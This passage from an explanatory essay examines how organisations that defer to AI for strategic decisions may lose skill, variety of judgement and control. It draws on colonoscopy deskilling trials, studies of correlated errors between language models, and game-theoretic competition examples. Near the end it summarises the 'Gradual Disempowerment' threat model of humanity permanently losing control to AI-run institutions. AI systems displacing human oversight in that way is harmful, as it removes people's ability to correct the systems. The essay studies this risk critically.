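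This selection also makes ignored warnings look more informative than they may be. Suppose organisations start 100 automation projects, of which 10 are bad, and specialists warn against 8 of the 10. Inquiries into the bad projects will usually find ignored warnings. Whether managers should have heeded them depends on how many of the 90 good projects specialists also warned against, and nobody investigated those projects.

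| Good projects that specialists also warned against | Bad projects stopped by obeying every warning | Good projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 90 | 8 | 5 |
| 60 of 90 | 8 | 60 |

Inquiries reveal *d*, the share of errors that experts catch, but not *f*, the share of good decisions that they would wrongly reject. An organisation could estimate both by recording every objection when an expert makes it, including objections to projects that later succeed.

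The warning about Robodebt deserved attention even without such a record because, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, it concerned a specific fact that anyone could check. The officials said the law required using fortnightly income, and a minister or manager who doubted them could have asked an independent lawyer to read the Act.

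## What long reliance does to skill, variety of judgement and control

The lawyers who warned against Robodebt knew the Social Security Act without relying on software. An organisation that has relied on an AI system for twenty years may no longer employ anyone like them. Over time, rivals that rely on the same few models could also come to make the same mistakes, and competition could push them to hand over more decisions than any of them would have chosen. Researchers have measured some loss of skill and found that different models tend to make the same errors, though mostly in areas other than strategy, while the loss of control is still a projection.

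### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI weakens skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software and counted what doctors found when they worked without it.

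According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors were all experienced. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

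The study was observational, so differences in patients or season could explain part of the drop, although the drop persisted after statistical adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

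| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was gone than before it was introduced. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same months, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, and cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marker without losing the ability to search. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

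The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss either. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Even a modest loss of skill could cancel out the benefit of a supervisor's review. In the earlier example of a system that was right 80% of the time, the utility's engineer corrected 100 errors and spoiled 80 good answers over 1,000 recommendations. If she caught 21% fewer errors, the same relative drop as in Poland, she would correct 79 and still spoil 80. The utility would do slightly better without her review. Nobody knows whether strategic judgement declines at a similar rate.

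### Managers and their successors

Research on managers is mostly theoretical. In the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues proposed a model of how generative AI could affect managers' practical wisdom, such as knowing what deserves attention in a dispute with a supplier. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, the model describes how managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut, so they stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to form a judgement. It also describes how managers who know they will have to justify a decision use AI to test their own reasoning, which improves their judgement.

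Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, points out that the model still needs empirical testing. The closest evidence he cites is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers described their own thinking, so the survey can't show that AI changed it.

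In the hopeful half of their model, Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to think harder because AI often can't explain its answers, which leaves gaps for them to fill. But a manager may not notice a gap when the explanation is fluent. Accountability doesn't always help either, as the experiment with airline pilots showed.

The consultancy McKinsey is more worried about junior staff. In a report described by the news agency ANI, it says people learn to make decisions through practice and feedback, so companies that give this work to AI could run short of future strategy leaders. It mentions a strategy team that used AI to cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days. This is the opinion of a firm that sells advice on such problems, and ANI's account includes no measurements of junior employees' skills.

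The mechanism is plausible, though. The utility's financier can judge the engine's cost figures because she spent years building cost models that a superior corrected. If the engine now builds the models, her successor will have corrected far fewer of her own mistakes. The utility wouldn't notice until the financier retired, perhaps fifteen years after it stopped training people to replace her.

McKinsey also says that faster analysis would let companies review resource allocation quarterly or monthly instead of yearly. That could give junior staff more decisions to learn from, if they make some of them before seeing the engine's answer.

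### What earlier tools did to skill

A common reply is that tools have always caused people to lose some skills and gain others. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but the bridges they design are no worse as a result. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed, and a strategist's skill consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

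An expert who supervises an AI system needs her own skill to notice its errors, but she loses that skill as she relies on the system. People who use a calculator can safely get worse at long division because the calculator is almost never wrong. If the AI system became that dependable, the expert's loss of skill would matter much less, which is why supporters of deferring worry about it less than supporters of supervision do.

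AI might also train judgement. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway kept no significant gain. The idea remains untested for strategic decisions.

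### Ten utilities and one adviser

Even if every organisation in a country keeps its skills, together they could lose the variety in their judgement. Suppose ten connected utilities must each decide whether to build more capacity. In one case, each follows a different adviser, and the ten advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, with unrelated errors. In the other, all ten utilities follow one adviser, also wrong 10% of the time.

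| | Ten independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of utilities that get it wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none does | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that six or more do | About 1 in 6,800 | 10% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Each utility's own risk is the same in both columns, so no single utility has a reason to mind. The region does, because a utility that runs short can usually buy power from its neighbours, but not if all ten run short in the same week.

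A more accurate shared system only partly solves the problem. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the average number of mistakes would halve, but there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all ten utilities made the same mistake.

### How alike the models are

Organisations can buy systems from several companies, so the danger depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

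More accurate models tended more to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A board that buys the two best systems on the market from different companies may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these rejections are legitimate, since any competent screener would reject someone who can't do the job.

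Forecasting is closer to strategy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 past forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. However, he defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, so 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. All three models are also several generations old.

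Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also point out that models may have failed together on the multiple-choice questions simply because some questions are hard for everyone. After adjusting for difficulty on the same two sets of questions, they found that the excess agreement shrank sharply and in some cases turned slightly negative.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. As they put it, monoculture is hard to measure "precisely when monoculture exists". OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when the researchers used only those models, and the similarity appeared once they added other companies' models.

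If every engine underestimates the same winter, the ten utilities face an equally bad shortage whether the winter was hard to foresee or the engines shared a flaw. The cause matters when the utilities look for a remedy, because buying more varied systems helps only with a shared flaw.

All this evidence concerns models rather than the organisations that use them. Spiro tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions open both before and after the release, he found no clear effect once he allowed for people learning more about the outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he observed. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. Executives with less forecasting experience might be easier to influence.

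### When sameness does harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture in hiring, where every firm uses the same algorithm, is less harmful than its critics believe. Human decision-makers' errors are correlated too, since hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. The fair comparison for the ten utilities may therefore be with engineers and bankers who read the same trade press and went to the same universities, which would put the real risk somewhere between the two columns of the table.

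Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system can combine many different systems and match their combined accuracy, though they doubt this is practical. Firms that benefit from independent information also have a reason to seek it. In one model of hiring where firms choose freely between shared and independent methods, the overall value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible value, and usually much closer to it.

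These arguments apply better to hiring than to electricity. If every firm wrongly rejects the same applicant, someone else gets the job and the number of jobs stays the same, but when ten utilities have a shortage, no one else gains what their customers lose.

Strategy also often rewards being different from rivals, and language models seem to be bad at that. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared people and models in games that rewarded them for choosing either the same thing as others or something different. The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at diverging.

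In business advice too, Romasanta and colleagues found that models mostly favoured the same side of seven common dilemmas, whatever the company's circumstances. For example, they favoured long-term over short-term plans, and standing out from competitors over selling a standard product at a low price. Levina (2026), one of the researchers, describes the choices as almost uniform over thousands of simulations. If most companies in an industry follow the advice to stand out, those that ignore it will face less competition in the low-price market.

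Markets may correct some of this sameness. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The models' first choices were extremely similar, but whether they stayed similar depended on the market's rules. Similarly, if all ten utilities want batteries, prices will rise and some engines will change their recommendation, which helps the utilities that haven't yet signed a contract.

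### Competition rewards those who defer

An organisation might see all these risks and still be unable to act on them alone. Suppose two companies compete to build power plants, and both have experts review the engine's plans. A company that drops the review bids sooner and takes $10m of business from a rival that still reviews, but its extra mistakes cost it $4m. The invented figures below show one company's gain or loss compared with when both keep their reviews.

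| | Rival reviews | Rival defers |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | $0 | −$10m |
| Company defers | +$6m | −$4m |

Deferring is better for the company whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both defer and both end up $4m worse off than if neither had.

As Hedden and Raghavan explain, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall. In their model, two firms hire one person each, using either a private ranking of candidates or a more accurate public one. Each firm can be better off with the public ranking whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, the two hires can be worse on average than if both had used private rankings, because the second firm adds no information of its own. The loss is modest and occurs only under certain conditions.

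*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse orders. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, competition rewards the companies and countries that use them, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. For instance, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens than one that taxes their wages.

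Each step can be sensible. No one has to decide that institutions should depend less on human judgement, and no AI system has to deceive people or seize power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against the laws that would restrain them. They think this could lead to a permanent loss of human control, and possibly to extinction.

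The argument doesn't establish that people would lose their influence once they stopped being needed as workers, because they could keep it through elections and ownership. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these formal powers would last long without the informal ones behind them, but no modern society has yet tested this.

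The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a more modest claim. It treats autonomy mainly as individuals' ability to make informed choices and act on them. It says early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. Its examples include the drop in detection in Poland, so the report shouldn't count as separate confirmation of that study.

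Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment itself, and measuring it would be hard. There are small signs of the first step, such as the OpenAI researcher's remark about models reading each other's work. But an organisation could depend heavily on AI in this way and still keep firm control of its goals.

### Whether losses would correct the mistake

Optimists reply that firms that defer badly lose money, so they either change course or go out of business. Zillow closed its home-buying business within months of its losses becoming visible. In the two-company example, if the engine were so much worse that dropping the review cost $12m in mistakes instead of $4m, each company would do better to keep the review whatever its rival did.

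This correction is slower for strategic decisions, because the companies would lose the $12m years after winning the business. It also depends on variety, because investors usually spot bad management by comparing a company with its rivals. If all the rivals made the same mistake by following the same engine, the losses would look like bad luck for the whole industry. Even a company that identified the cause would need people who could decide without the engine, and it may have stopped training them. Ministries have no competitors that could put them out of business, and the Dutch childcare scandal lasted about eight years.

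The utility could stay able to stop relying on the engine by having its staff work through some decisions without it each year, and by using a second system for the rest. Both measures cost money every year and help only if the engine fails, so a company under pressure from its competitors will be tempted to cut them. A regulator could remove the temptation by requiring both of every utility, much as banking regulators make every bank hold capital against losses that most of them won't suffer in a given year.
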